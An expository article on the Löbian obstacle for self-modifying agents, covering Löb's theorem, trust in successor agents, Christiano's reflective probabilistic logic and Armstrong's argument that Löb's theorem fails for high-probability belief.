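# Does probability remove the Löbian obstacle? Self-trust and trust in successors under probabilistic belief

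## What is the Löbian obstacle, and why might probability help?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty in the theory of agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. It arises for an idealised agent that acts only when it can prove, in a fixed system of logic, that the action will serve its goal. Such an agent may consider building a successor, either a second agent or a changed version of its own program. If the successor also acts only on proofs, and its proof system is as strong as the builder's, the builder cannot in general prove that the successor's actions will be good. It therefore cannot approve the successor, even when an outside observer would approve it at once.

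The Löbian obstacle is named after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the theorem's consequence for self-modifying agents in 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Much of the later work has come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

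### How a formal system describes its own proofs

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a computer can check it. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "the system T proves the sentence φ".

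The sentences of PA are about numbers, so PA can only talk about proofs if they are represented as numbers. Kurt Gödel did this in 1931 by giving every string of symbols a code number. "n is the code of a proof of the sentence with code m" then becomes a relation between numbers that a computer can decide. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that, for any particular numbers, PA proves that such a relation holds if it does and that it fails if it doesn't. The sentence □φ abbreviates "some number is the code of a proof of φ". If φ has a proof, PA can confirm □φ by checking one number. If φ has none, refuting □φ means excluding infinitely many numbers at once, which is much harder than excluding each of them separately.

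Codes also make self-reference possible. For any property F of sentences that the language can express, the diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence S for which T ⊢ S ↔ F('S'), where 'S' stands for the code of S. To construct S, let diag be the operation that takes the code of a formula with a blank in it, fills the blank with that same code, and returns the code of the result. A computer can carry this out, so the language can express it. Now let D(x) be the formula F(diag(x)), let d be its code, and let S be D(d). Then S is F(diag(d)), and diag(d) is the code of D(d), which is S itself. Gödel used the lemma with "is not provable" as F and got a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability.

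Löb's theorem needs only three further facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a code, and T can check that code. The rule applies only to sentences that T has proved, so it differs from the sentence φ → □φ, which T does not prove in general. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. Proving D3 requires carrying out the argument for D1 inside T, which takes about a dozen tedious pages. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a more complicated set of conditions in 1939, and Löb reduced them to these.

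### Löb's theorem

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. For a single sentence φ, this means □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. So even if PA is sound, it can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves, and for those the implication is trivial.

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, whose history the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H, is provable. The answer isn't obvious, since H could be either provable and true or unprovable and false without contradicting what it says. Löb's theorem shows that H is provable, because half of the equivalence is □H → H.

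The proof copies the bad reasoning in Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional it states holds, and since S is true by supposition, Santa Claus exists. We have derived "Santa Claus exists" from "S is true", which establishes the conditional. The conditional is S, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb replaced "true" with "provable". Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines.

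| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | D1 on line 2 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | D2 on line 3 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | D2 on line 4 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | D3 |
| 7 | □S → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | line 9 and the other half of line 1 |
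| 11 | □S | D1 on line 10 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 can be derived for any φ and are harmless because they end in □φ rather than φ. Line 8 uses the assumption to remove the box, and the rest of the Santa Claus argument then follows.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T proves no contradiction, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this strength proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

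### The builder and its successor

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's scheme an agent A1 has a goal G and may build a successor A0. A1 may do so only if it proves that whatever A0 goes on to do will achieve G. A0 works under the same kind of rule, and takes an action b only if it has a proof that b achieves G. (The original also lets through actions that change nothing, which makes no difference to the argument.)

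A1 can read A0's program and prove from it that, for every action b, if A0 takes b then □(b achieves G). A1 needs the same statement without the box. To remove the box, it needs □φ → φ, with "b achieves G" as φ, for all b at once, because it does not know which b A0 will choose.

A1's ignorance of A0's action is a deliberate part of the setup. If A1 could work out the action in advance, it could prove directly that the action achieves G, without having to trust A0. But then A0 would be no cleverer than A1, and there would be little reason to build it. MIRI's *New report*, which announced a survey of this work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, uses the term "Vingean principle" for the idea that an agent has to reason abstractly about smarter successors, because predicting their actions in detail would require being as smart as they are. The same announcement says that real agents are unlikely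 to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The defence of the proof-based model is that no better formal model of such abstract reasoning was available.

Suppose A1 and A0 use the same system T, and T contains the missing step for every b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves "b achieves G" for every b, good or bad, so A1 would approve of A0 and of anything else. If people have reason to believe T is consistent, T does not contain the step, and A1 cannot approve of A0 in this way.

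Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found the same gap in a design that looks more like cautious engineering. Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The component proposes an action, along with a proof in T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the fallback policy. The designers can easily justify this arrangement because either the agent does what the fallback prescribes, or T has proved that the alternative is no worse, and what T proves is true.

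The agent then considers a rewrite that leaves this architecture in place. It has to prove that the rewrite will put the new version in charge, that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that the new version will never do worse than its own fallback. Fallenstein and Soares take the first two claims as given, since they concern the environment. The third is what the designers had to justify for the original agent. The agent cannot repeat their argument, because it relies on the principle that whatever T proves is true, which T lacks. Adding this principle to T as an axiom would let T prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

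They argue that the problem also affects Gödel machines, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite themselves once they prove that the rewrite is an improvement. The alternative to a rewrite is to remain a Gödel machine. The machine cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it cannot rule out that, if left unchanged, it would accept a faulty proof and by luck adopt the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

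The obstacle also affects an agent's trust in its past self. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent short of memory that writes a difficult theorem φ in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can work out that it must have proved φ, so it has □φ. But it still cannot conclude φ without finding the proof again.

### Weaker and weaker successors

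Under Löb's theorem, a system can still prove a weaker one sound. Let T0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tn+1 consist of Tn plus the axioms "if Tn proves φ(k), then φ(k)", for every formula φ and every number k. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. Fallenstein and Soares point out that after seven rewrites the agent is down to T0 and cannot use this argument to justify another.

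A larger starting number only postpones the end. Starting from a system above all the finitely numbered ones does not help either, because the agent must still give its successor a particular level below its own. Logicians number such infinite levels with ordinals, and every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

An agent that steps down a level loses some theorems, even though the step was supposed to be self-improvement. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching creature, which grows new ones by a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, however badly he plays. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. Adding axioms for the soundness of PA makes that statement provable.

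A tower of systems can also run the other way, with T0 trusting T1, T1 trusting T2, and so on forever. The simplest version is inconsistent. T0 can prove that any proof in T0 becomes a proof in T1 when every index in it goes up by one. Since T0 trusts T1, it ends up trusting itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein found a more careful construction, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each trusts the next, but only for sentences of the form "for every time t, P holds up to t", where a computer can check each case. For example, P could be "the AI does not destroy the world". An agent with these systems can justify an unlimited number of rewrites, so the obstacle is not absolute even for agents that demand proof. But the agent has to change its system at every step, and it still cannot approve an exact copy of itself.

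### A game with one bad move

A small game shows how the obstacle can leave agents worse off. An infinite sequence of agents A0, A1, A2, … all reason in PA, now numbered upward so that An+1 comes after An. Each agent in turn chooses one of three moves. Quit and Explode both end the game, with payoffs of 0 and −10. Continue gives An 2⁻ⁿ plus the payoff from the next agent's move. If everyone continues, A0 gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. An does better by continuing than by quitting even if the next agent quits, and Continue can be a mistake only if a later agent explodes.

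Every agent has a finite list that pairs moves with payoff levels, ordered from the highest level to the lowest. For each pair in turn, it searches, with no time limit, for a PA proof that the move yields at least that level. It makes the first move for which it finds a proof.

Suppose that the list of An+1 starts with Explode at level 1. No proof exists that exploding yields at least 1, because it yields −10, so An+1 skips this entry and in fact will not explode. To prove this in PA, An would have to prove that PA contains no proof of "−10 is at least 1". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so proving that PA does not prove this one would prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Since An cannot prove that An+1 won't explode, the best guarantee it can find for Continue is 2⁻ⁿ − 10, which is never more than −9. Quit guarantees 0, so An quits as long as its list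 contains some level above −9 and not above 0.

Other lists lead to a better result. Suppose PA proves that every agent's list starts with Continue, at a level just under 2¹⁻ⁿ, the full amount that An would collect if everyone continued. Let C be the sentence "every agent continues". If PA proves C, it also proves that Continue yields the full amount, so every agent's first search succeeds and every agent continues. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA ⊢ □C → C. Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle to trust elsewhere, here gives PA ⊢ C, so each agent can trust its successors to continue, and all the agents do continue.

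This trust is fragile. The argument still works if An+1 first considers Quit at some positive level no higher than 2⁻ⁿ, because an inconsistency in PA would then make An+1 quit, and An would still have its 2⁻ⁿ. But a single Explode entry ahead of the right entry for Continue destroys the trust, even though the successors are equally harmless in both cases. Whether an agent can rely on its successors therefore depends on the order in which they look for proofs, which has nothing to do with how reliable they are.

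### From "provably right" to "very probably right"

The agent gives up a sure gain because PA might be inconsistent, a possibility that hardly any mathematician takes seriously. An agent that acts on proofs cannot treat that possibility as unlikely. If it cannot rule out an explosion, it must give the explosion full weight. An agent that used probabilities could weight the loss by its small probability.

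People seem to rely on their own future judgement without proof that it is sound. Someone who puts off a decision until next week, for example, trusts next week's judgement while knowing that it may be wrong. Löb's theorem is about what is "provably right", and its proof uses rules D1, D2 and D3 in nearly every step. "Very probably right" may not obey those rules. If it doesn't, an agent might be highly confident, but not certain, that what it confidently believes is true. It could then extend the same trust to a successor that reasons just as it does, without requiring each successor to use a weaker system than the last.

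Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, cite this as the reason to expect much simpler results about trust when agents reason with probabilities, but add that Armstrong did not prove such a result. The theorem's failure does not by itself provide a working scheme for approving successors. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the 2013 post that announced a probabilistic logic by Paul Christiano and colleagues, warned against regarding the obstacle as resolved. Resolving it would require a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. The later workshop list in *Vingean Reflection* still described it as unknown whether Christiano's logic gets past the obstacle.

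Fallenstein and Soares expected related problems outside proof-based systems too. The diagonal lemma is a likely source, because it works for any property that the agent's language can express. If the language can express "has probability below one half", then it contains a sentence equivalent to the claim that that sentence's own probability is below one half, and the agent has to give the sentence some probability.

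## How can a probability assignment describe itself without contradiction?

A sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below one half closely resembles the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". In the 1930s Alfred Tarski used the liar to prove that no consistent system like PA can define truth for its own language. Suppose such a system T had a formula True(x) for which T ⊢ φ ↔ True('φ') for every sentence φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to "is not true", gives a sentence S for which T ⊢ S ↔ ¬True('S'). But T also proves S ↔ True('S'), so T is inconsistent.

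Logicians usually respond in one of two ways. Some define truth for a language only in a richer language, called a metalanguage. Defining truth for the metalanguage then takes a still richer language, so no language defines its own truth. Others treat the liar sentence, and sentences like it, as neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reprints a passage on this second approach from a paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They found it unsatisfying because such a language has no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined, and because many sentences end up undefined although nothing is paradoxical about them.

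*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) replaces the truth predicate with probabilities. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for a probability assignment over all its own sentences, and that assignment can be right about itself up to an error smaller than any positive fraction. The paper argues that this gives up very little, since people have to treat most meaningful statements as uncertain anyway.

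### Probabilities for sentences about probabilities

The construction starts from a language L that can code its own sentences and name rational numbers, and a consistent theory T in that language, such as PA or ZFC. Adding a function symbol P to L gives a larger language, L'. An assignment P gives a number to every sentence of L', including sentences that contain the symbol P. The letter P therefore denotes both the assignment and the symbol. P(φ) is the number that the assignment gives to φ, while P('φ') is an expression inside L' that could so far stand for any number.

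P is coherent if it assigns probability 1 to logical truths, assigns equal probabilities to logically equivalent sentences, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ) for all sentences φ and ψ. P must also assign probability 1 to every axiom of T. It then assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T, however long the proof, which no real reasoner could do.

A coherent assignment amounts to uncertainty about which complete theory is right. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every φ, either φ or ¬φ. We can draw one at random by going through a list of the sentences of L'. For each sentence that the earlier choices leave undecided, we add the sentence with its probability given those choices, and otherwise add its negation. The chance that the finished theory contains φ is P(φ). Conversely, every probability distribution over complete theories that extend T yields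 a coherent assignment.

The *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* points out that a coherent assignment P can have P(φ) = 1 and yet give probability 0 to the sentence P('φ') = 1. The probability rules allow this because the symbol P in that sentence could stand for a different assignment, and a further principle is needed to tie it to P.

### Why exact self-knowledge fails

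The obvious principle is that if P(φ) = x, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence P('φ') = x. But the diagonal lemma provides a sentence G with

G ↔ P('G') < 0.3.

Suppose P(G) = 0.2. By introspection, P assigns probability 1 to P('G') = 0.2, and so to P('G') < 0.3. Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.3, P(G) = 1. Suppose instead that P(G) = 0.8. Then P assigns probability 1 to P('G') = 0.8, which implies ¬G, so P(G) = 0. If P(G) = 0.3, P(G) would again have to be 0, because 0.3 is not below 0.3. No value of P(G) is therefore consistent with P assigning probability 1 to that exact value. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) describes the same conflict between introspection and the probability axioms, and is one of several attempts to decide which of the two to relax.

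A contradiction can arise even if the probability assignment has to describe itself exactly only about certainty. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1" to a small theory of probabilities that apply to sentences about themselves. Let λ be equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the axiom would give probability 1 to "λ has probability 1", and therefore to ¬λ, but λ and ¬λ cannot both have probability 1. So λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ, and the theory has proved λ. The theory's rules give probability 1 to whatever it proves, so λ also has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

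The last step applies those rules to a sentence whose proof used the new axiom. The argument therefore rules out adding the principle as an axiom, but some assignment might still satisfy it. A principle can be true of an assignment that does not give it probability 1, and Christiano's construction depends on this difference.

### Knowing oneself almost exactly

The outer reflection principle replaces exact values with open intervals. For every sentence φ of L' and all rational numbers a and b,

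if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

The endpoints may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the principle also covers sentences with probability 0 or 1.

For the sentence G above, the principle allows only P(G) = 0.3. If P(G) < 0.3, then P gives probability 1 to P('G') < 0.3, and hence to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) > 0.3, then P gives probability 1 to P('G') > 0.3, and hence 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. P(G) = 0.3 avoids contradiction because the principle then requires P to give probability 1 to 0.2999 < P('G') < 0.3001, and to every narrower interval of this kind, but none of these determines whether P('G') is below 0.3. Since G is equivalent to P('G') < 0.3, P gives probability 0.3 to P('G') being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its being at least 0.3.

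The intervals have to be open. If the principle allowed a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(G) = 0.3 would fall in the interval from 0.3 to 1, so P would give probability 1 to P('G') ≥ 0.3. P(G) would then be 0, which contradicts P(G) = 0.3.

When the result appeared, Abram Demski asked whether an assignment could satisfy the principle trivially, by giving probability 1 to all interval sentences, right or wrong. Christiano replied that coherence prevents this. P('φ') stands for a single number, so P cannot give probability 1 both to P('φ') < 0.4 and to P('φ') > 0.6. The principle therefore also works in the other direction:

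if P(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

An assignment P that satisfies the principle gives probability 0 to any claim about its own values that is wrong by a definite margin. If P(φ) is below a, for example, P gives probability 1 to P('φ') < a, and therefore probability 0 to the claim that P('φ') lies between a and b. The same reasoning applies if P(φ) is above b.

The probability assignment P can still be wrong about its own values by less than any positive margin. In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Stuart Armstrong gave an example that simplifies to A ↔ P('A') < 1. If P(A) were below 1, P would give probability 1 to P('A') < 1, and hence to A, which is a contradiction. So P(A) = 1. But then P also gives probability 1 to P('A') < 1, which is false. Christiano accepted this and would have preferred exact statements, but he thought the limitation modest. He compared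 it with never relying on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when writing code.

### The fixed-point proof

None of this shows that an assignment satisfying the principle exists. Such an assignment has to give probabilities to G, A and every other sentence of L' at once, and the sentences refer to each other's probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one exists.

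For any coherent assignment P, let R(P) be the set of coherent assignments Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b whenever a < P(φ) < b. Q can differ from P. P satisfies the outer reflection principle exactly when P is in R(P), which makes P a fixed point of R.

The sentence G illustrates this. If P(G) = 0.1, every Q in R(P) gives probability 1 to P('G') < 0.3, so Q(G) = 1. If P(G) = 0.8, then Q(G) = 0. If P(G) = 0.3, Q only has to give probability 1 to P('G') lying in each open interval around 0.3, so Q(G) can be anything from 0 to 1. On a graph of Q(G) against P(G), the possible values form a horizontal line at height 1 to the left of 0.3, a vertical segment at 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0 to the right. The diagonal Q(G) = P(G) crosses the vertical segment at height 0.3. Under the exact principle that segment would be missing, and the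 diagonal would not meet any possible value.

Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this picture to any finite number of dimensions. Here there is one dimension for each of the infinitely many sentences of L', so the proof needs Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg's later version for infinite-dimensional spaces. That version places conditions on the space of assignments and on the map.

The space must be non-empty, convex and compact. It is non-empty because any complete theory that extends T gives a member, which assigns 1 to the sentences in the theory and 0 to the rest. Convexity means that a weighted average of two members is also a member. This holds because a weighted average of two probability distributions over complete theories is another such distribution. Compactness means that every sequence of assignments has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a member of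 the space. We can choose a subsequence whose values converge on the first sentence, then take a further subsequence whose values also converge on the second, and so on. The limit is coherent because the rules of coherence are equations, which still hold in the limit when the values in them converge.

For each P, the set R(P) must be convex and non-empty. It is convex because if two assignments both give probability 1 to a sentence, so does any average of them. To show that it is non-empty, we can start with a structure in which the axioms of T hold and let the symbol P stand for the numbers that P actually gives. The axioms still hold because they do not contain the symbol. We then give probability 1 to every sentence that is true in this structure and 0 to every other sentence. The resulting assignment is coherent and describes P correctly, even if P describes itself very badly.

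This argument relies on the symbol P not appearing in T, which is awkward for set theory. ZFC has an axiom for each formula that can define a subset of a given set, and one would like to include formulas about probabilities. Benja Fallenstein sketched a version of the argument that covers the axioms for these formulas, and Christiano agreed that it looked right.

The last condition is that R has a closed graph, which means that if P₁, P₂, … converge to P, Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₙ describes Pₙ correctly, then Q describes P correctly. Suppose a < P(φ) < b for some sentence φ. Because the inequalities are strict, a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n onwards, so Qₙ gives probability 1 to a < P('φ') < b. Hence Q does too. This step would fail with closed intervals, because the values Pₙ(φ) could approach an endpoint from outside the interval.

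All the conditions hold, so some P belongs to R(P).

### No algorithm and no definition

The theorem gives no method for finding P, and no program could compute it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a later forum post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reporting joint work with Sam Eisenstat, shows that a coherent P is uncomputable whether or not it describes itself. Suppose a program could compute the values of a coherent P to any desired precision, with PA as the theory T. A second program could then run it on any sentence until the value is definitely not 0 or definitely not 1, answering "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second. It would answer "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every sentence that PA refutes. But there is a sentence E equivalent to "the second program answers no to E". If the answer is "no", PA can check the computation and so proves E, which means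 the answer should have been "yes". If the answer is "yes", PA can check that too and so refutes E, which means the answer should have been "no".

The proof does not need the Axiom of Choice, as Quinn Maurmann observed in *Notes/blog posts on two recent MIRI papers*, so the axiom is not what makes it non-constructive.

Outer reflection also does not determine a unique assignment. Let H be a sentence equivalent to P('H') > 0.5. If P(H) = 1, then P gives probability 1 to P('H') > 0.5 and therefore to H, which is consistent. P(H) = 0 and P(H) = 0.5 are also consistent. By contrast, Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's sentence, the counterpart of H for provability, is provable.

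The symbol P also has no definition in terms of L. Christiano asked whether a formula of the original language could define an assignment that reflects on that same formula. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat found such a formula. Their P is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right values, but it never indicates when they have settled.

Once P has a definition, T may prove things about P that conflict with the descriptions the fixed-point argument needs. To prevent this, the definition first searches for a proof in T that P does *not* have some finite pattern of values. If such a proof exists, P takes values in that pattern. If T is consistent, it contains no such proof, because T could also verify that the search had found the proof and that P had the forbidden pattern. T therefore cannot rule out any finite pattern, and a reflective assignment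 exists. The rest of the definition selects one using answers about which sentences are consistent with each other. However, T can prove very little about the P defined this way. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged that this weakens the definition's main potential use for reflective agents, which was to let the theory reason about the assignment concretely.

Tarski's theorem still limits which probability assignments arithmetic can define. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions that keep the standard meaning of arithmetical sentences, and so assign 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. An arithmetical definition of such a function would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible. Any coherent, arithmetically definable P must therefore be uncertain or mistaken about some sentences of arithmetic.

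### Numbers beyond all numbers

Christiano's original P also involves nonstandard numbers, because its errors about itself are smaller than every positive fraction. A commenter named tickli gave an example in the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Let Z be a sentence equivalent to P('Z') = 0. If P(Z) were positive, it would exceed 1/n for some n. P would then give probability 1 to P('Z') > 1/n, and hence probability 0 to Z. So P(Z) = 0, and P gives probability 1 to ¬Z, which is equivalent to P('Z') > 0.

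Every positive number is larger than 1/n for some whole number n, so P gives probability 1 to "for some n, P('Z') > 1/n". But since P(Z) = 0, outer reflection implies that, for each particular n, P gives probability 1 to "P('Z') < 1/n" and therefore probability 0 to "P('Z') > 1/n".

This violates countable additivity over the numbers, the rule that the probability that at least one of infinitely many claims is true is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 0 and the probability is 1. The distribution over complete theories still obeys the rule. The violation arises because a complete theory can contain the statement that a claim holds for some n, together with a denial of the claim for each of 1, 2, 3, …. Such a theory is consistent, since a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of the denials. It describes a non-standard number system, with extra numbers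 larger than all the ordinary ones, and P puts all its probability on such theories.

Fallenstein suggested interpreting the symbol P as standing for values that may differ from real numbers by infinitesimal amounts. The actual assignment P gives these values rounded to the nearest real number. In the 0.3 example, the symbol's value might be infinitesimally below or above 0.3. Both round to 0.3, but only the lower one makes G true.

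P cannot give positive probability to any single complete theory either, as another argument by tickli shows. Let B be any sentence with positive probability, and let p be a rational number between one third and two thirds of P(B). By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C equivalent to "B, and the probability of B∧C is below p". If P(B∧C) were below p, P would give probability 1 to the statement that it is, so P(B∧C) would equal P(B), which is more than p. If P(B∧C) were above p, C would have probability 0, and so would B∧C. So P(B∧C) = p, and C splits B into two parts, each with at most two thirds of B's probability. Repeating this on each part makes the probabilities shrink toward 0, so every complete theory has probability 0. Some paradoxical sentences therefore remain uncertain, however many other sentences P gives probability 0 or 1.

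### Is there a hidden metalanguage?

The same commenter suspected that the theorem depended on an unstated metalanguage. The first draft could be read this way because it stated the outer reflection principle only for sentences of L, which do not contain the symbol P. With that restriction the theorem is trivial. We can assign 1 to the sentences of some complete theory in L and 0 to the other sentences of L, then interpret P as giving these values. This is Tarski's hierarchy, with P in the upper language and all the sentences it describes in the lower one.

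The restriction was a misprint. Fallenstein and Christiano pointed out that the proof covers all of L', where probabilities of 0 and 1 are not enough. For example, a sentence G equivalent to P('G') < 0.5 must get probability 0.5. In Tarski's hierarchy a truth predicate never applies to sentences that contain it, but P does apply to sentences that contain P, and those sentences make the theorem hard. The objection that the theorem merely rebuilds the hierarchy is therefore wrong.

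The complaint that nothing in the theorem makes P definable was correct, and Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat's construction answers it only with a theory that proves little about P. Stating the principle also involves a metalanguage, as *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* says explicitly. The principle compares the actual number P(φ) with a sentence about P('φ'), but L' has no separate expression for the actual number. L' contains only the individual results of the comparison, such as 0.29 < P('G') < 0.31, and P assigns each of them probability 1.

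L' can also express a general version, the inner reflection principle, by using the symbol P throughout. Christiano said in the 2013 discussion that the general statement is true but that P assigns it probability 0. The builder in the Löbian obstacle needed a general statement of this kind, which separate facts about particular probabilities do not provide.

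## Does Löb's theorem hold when proof is replaced by high probability?

Löb's proof relies on D3, the condition that a system can recognise its own proofs. The assignment that Christiano and his colleagues constructed also recognises its own probabilities, but only up to an error smaller than any positive fraction. In 2013, soon after their result appeared, Stuart Armstrong found that even this small an error is enough to stop Löb's theorem. The usual proof fails at one step, and a simple counterexample rules out any other proof.

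To state a probabilistic version of the theorem, let □_a φ stand for P('φ') ≥ 1−a, so that □_0.1 φ means "φ has probability at least 90%". The number a is the error that the belief allows. ⊢ φ still means that the system proves φ, but Armstrong also counts showing φ with probability 1 as proving it. For Christiano's assignment P, we can therefore take the system to be the set of all sentences with probability 1. The candidate theorem is:

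if ⊢ □_a Q → Q for some a < 1, then ⊢ Q.

If Löb's theorem held for high probability, probability would help little with the Löbian obstacle. An agent could prove "if I am at least 90% sure of Q, then Q" only for sentences Q that it could already prove.

### Löb's proof with the errors written in

Armstrong replaced the three derivability conditions with versions that allow for error:

- D1′: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □_c φ for every c > 0.
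- D2′: ⊢ □_a (φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_c ψ), where c = a + b.
- D3′: ⊢ □_a φ → □_c □_b φ, for every b > a and every c > 0.

By D1′, the system can show that anything it proves has probability arbitrarily close to 1. D2′ is modus ponens, with the errors of the premises added together in the conclusion. D3′ is a form of self-knowledge. If φ has probability at least 96%, the system is virtually certain that φ has probability at least 95.9%, or any other figure below 96%, but D3′ doesn't guarantee this for 96% itself.

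The implication φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. Suppose this happens in 10% of cases, φ and ψ are both false in another 10%, and both are true in the rest. Then φ → ψ and φ each have probability 90%, but ψ has only 80%. One reader objected to D2′ on the grounds that the probabilities should be multiplied, giving 81%. That would be right if 90% were the conditional probability of ψ given φ, rather than the probability of φ → ψ. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) shows in general that the conclusion can be less probable than the premises, and proves Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem that avoids this weakening.

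Suppose ⊢ □_0.1 Q → Q. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 95%, then Q". The system then proves each of these lines.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□_0.05 L → Q) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □_0.03 (L → (□_0.05 L → Q)) | D1′ on half of line 1 |
| 3 | □_0.04 L → □_0.07 (□_0.05 L → Q) | D2′ on line 2 |
| 4 | □_0.04 L → (□_0.03 □_0.05 L → □_0.1 Q) | D2′ on line 3 |
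| 5 | □_0.04 L → □_0.03 □_0.05 L | D3′ |
| 6 | □_0.04 L → □_0.1 Q | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □_0.1 Q → Q | the assumption |
| 8 | □_0.04 L → Q | lines 6 and 7 |

At this point the original proof used the other half of line 1 to conclude L. That would require □_0.05 L → Q, which means that Q holds if L has probability at least 95%. Line 8 is weaker because it requires a probability of at least 96%, so the proof does not cover the case where L's probability is at least 95% but below 96%.

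The gap comes from line 5, where D3′ requires the inner error to be larger than the outer error. If L is built with error b, the proof reaches □_d L → Q only for d < b. Replacing 0.04 with a value closer to 0.05, such as 0.049 or 0.0499, narrows the gap but never closes it. If D3′ also held for b = a, we could choose the other errors to fit and get □_0.05 L → Q. This would give ⊢ L, then ⊢ □_0.05 L by D1′, and then ⊢ Q.

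The gap matters because the probability of L can fall inside it. Suppose Q is a contradiction. Then L is equivalent to P('L') < 0.95, which makes it a probabilistic liar sentence, and outer reflection forces P(L) to be exactly 0.95. This value stays just outside the limit in line 8, however close to 95% we set that limit.

### A counterexample

The failure of one proof does not show that the theorem is false. Even for ordinary provability, *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that a form of Löb's theorem still holds when D3 is replaced by a weaker condition. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether another proof might work for probability.

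Armstrong's counterexample rules this out. It needs D1′ and one further assumption, that the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let F be any contradiction. The system proves ¬F, so by D1′ it proves P('¬F') ≥ 1−b for every b > 0. It follows that

⊢ P('F') ≤ b for every b > 0.

For any a < 1, we can choose b smaller than 1−a. The system then proves that P('F') is below 1−a, which refutes □_a F. A refuted statement implies everything, so ⊢ □_a F → F. If the candidate theorem were true, the system would therefore prove F, but it proves ¬F. So the candidate theorem fails for every a < 1 in every consistent system of this kind.

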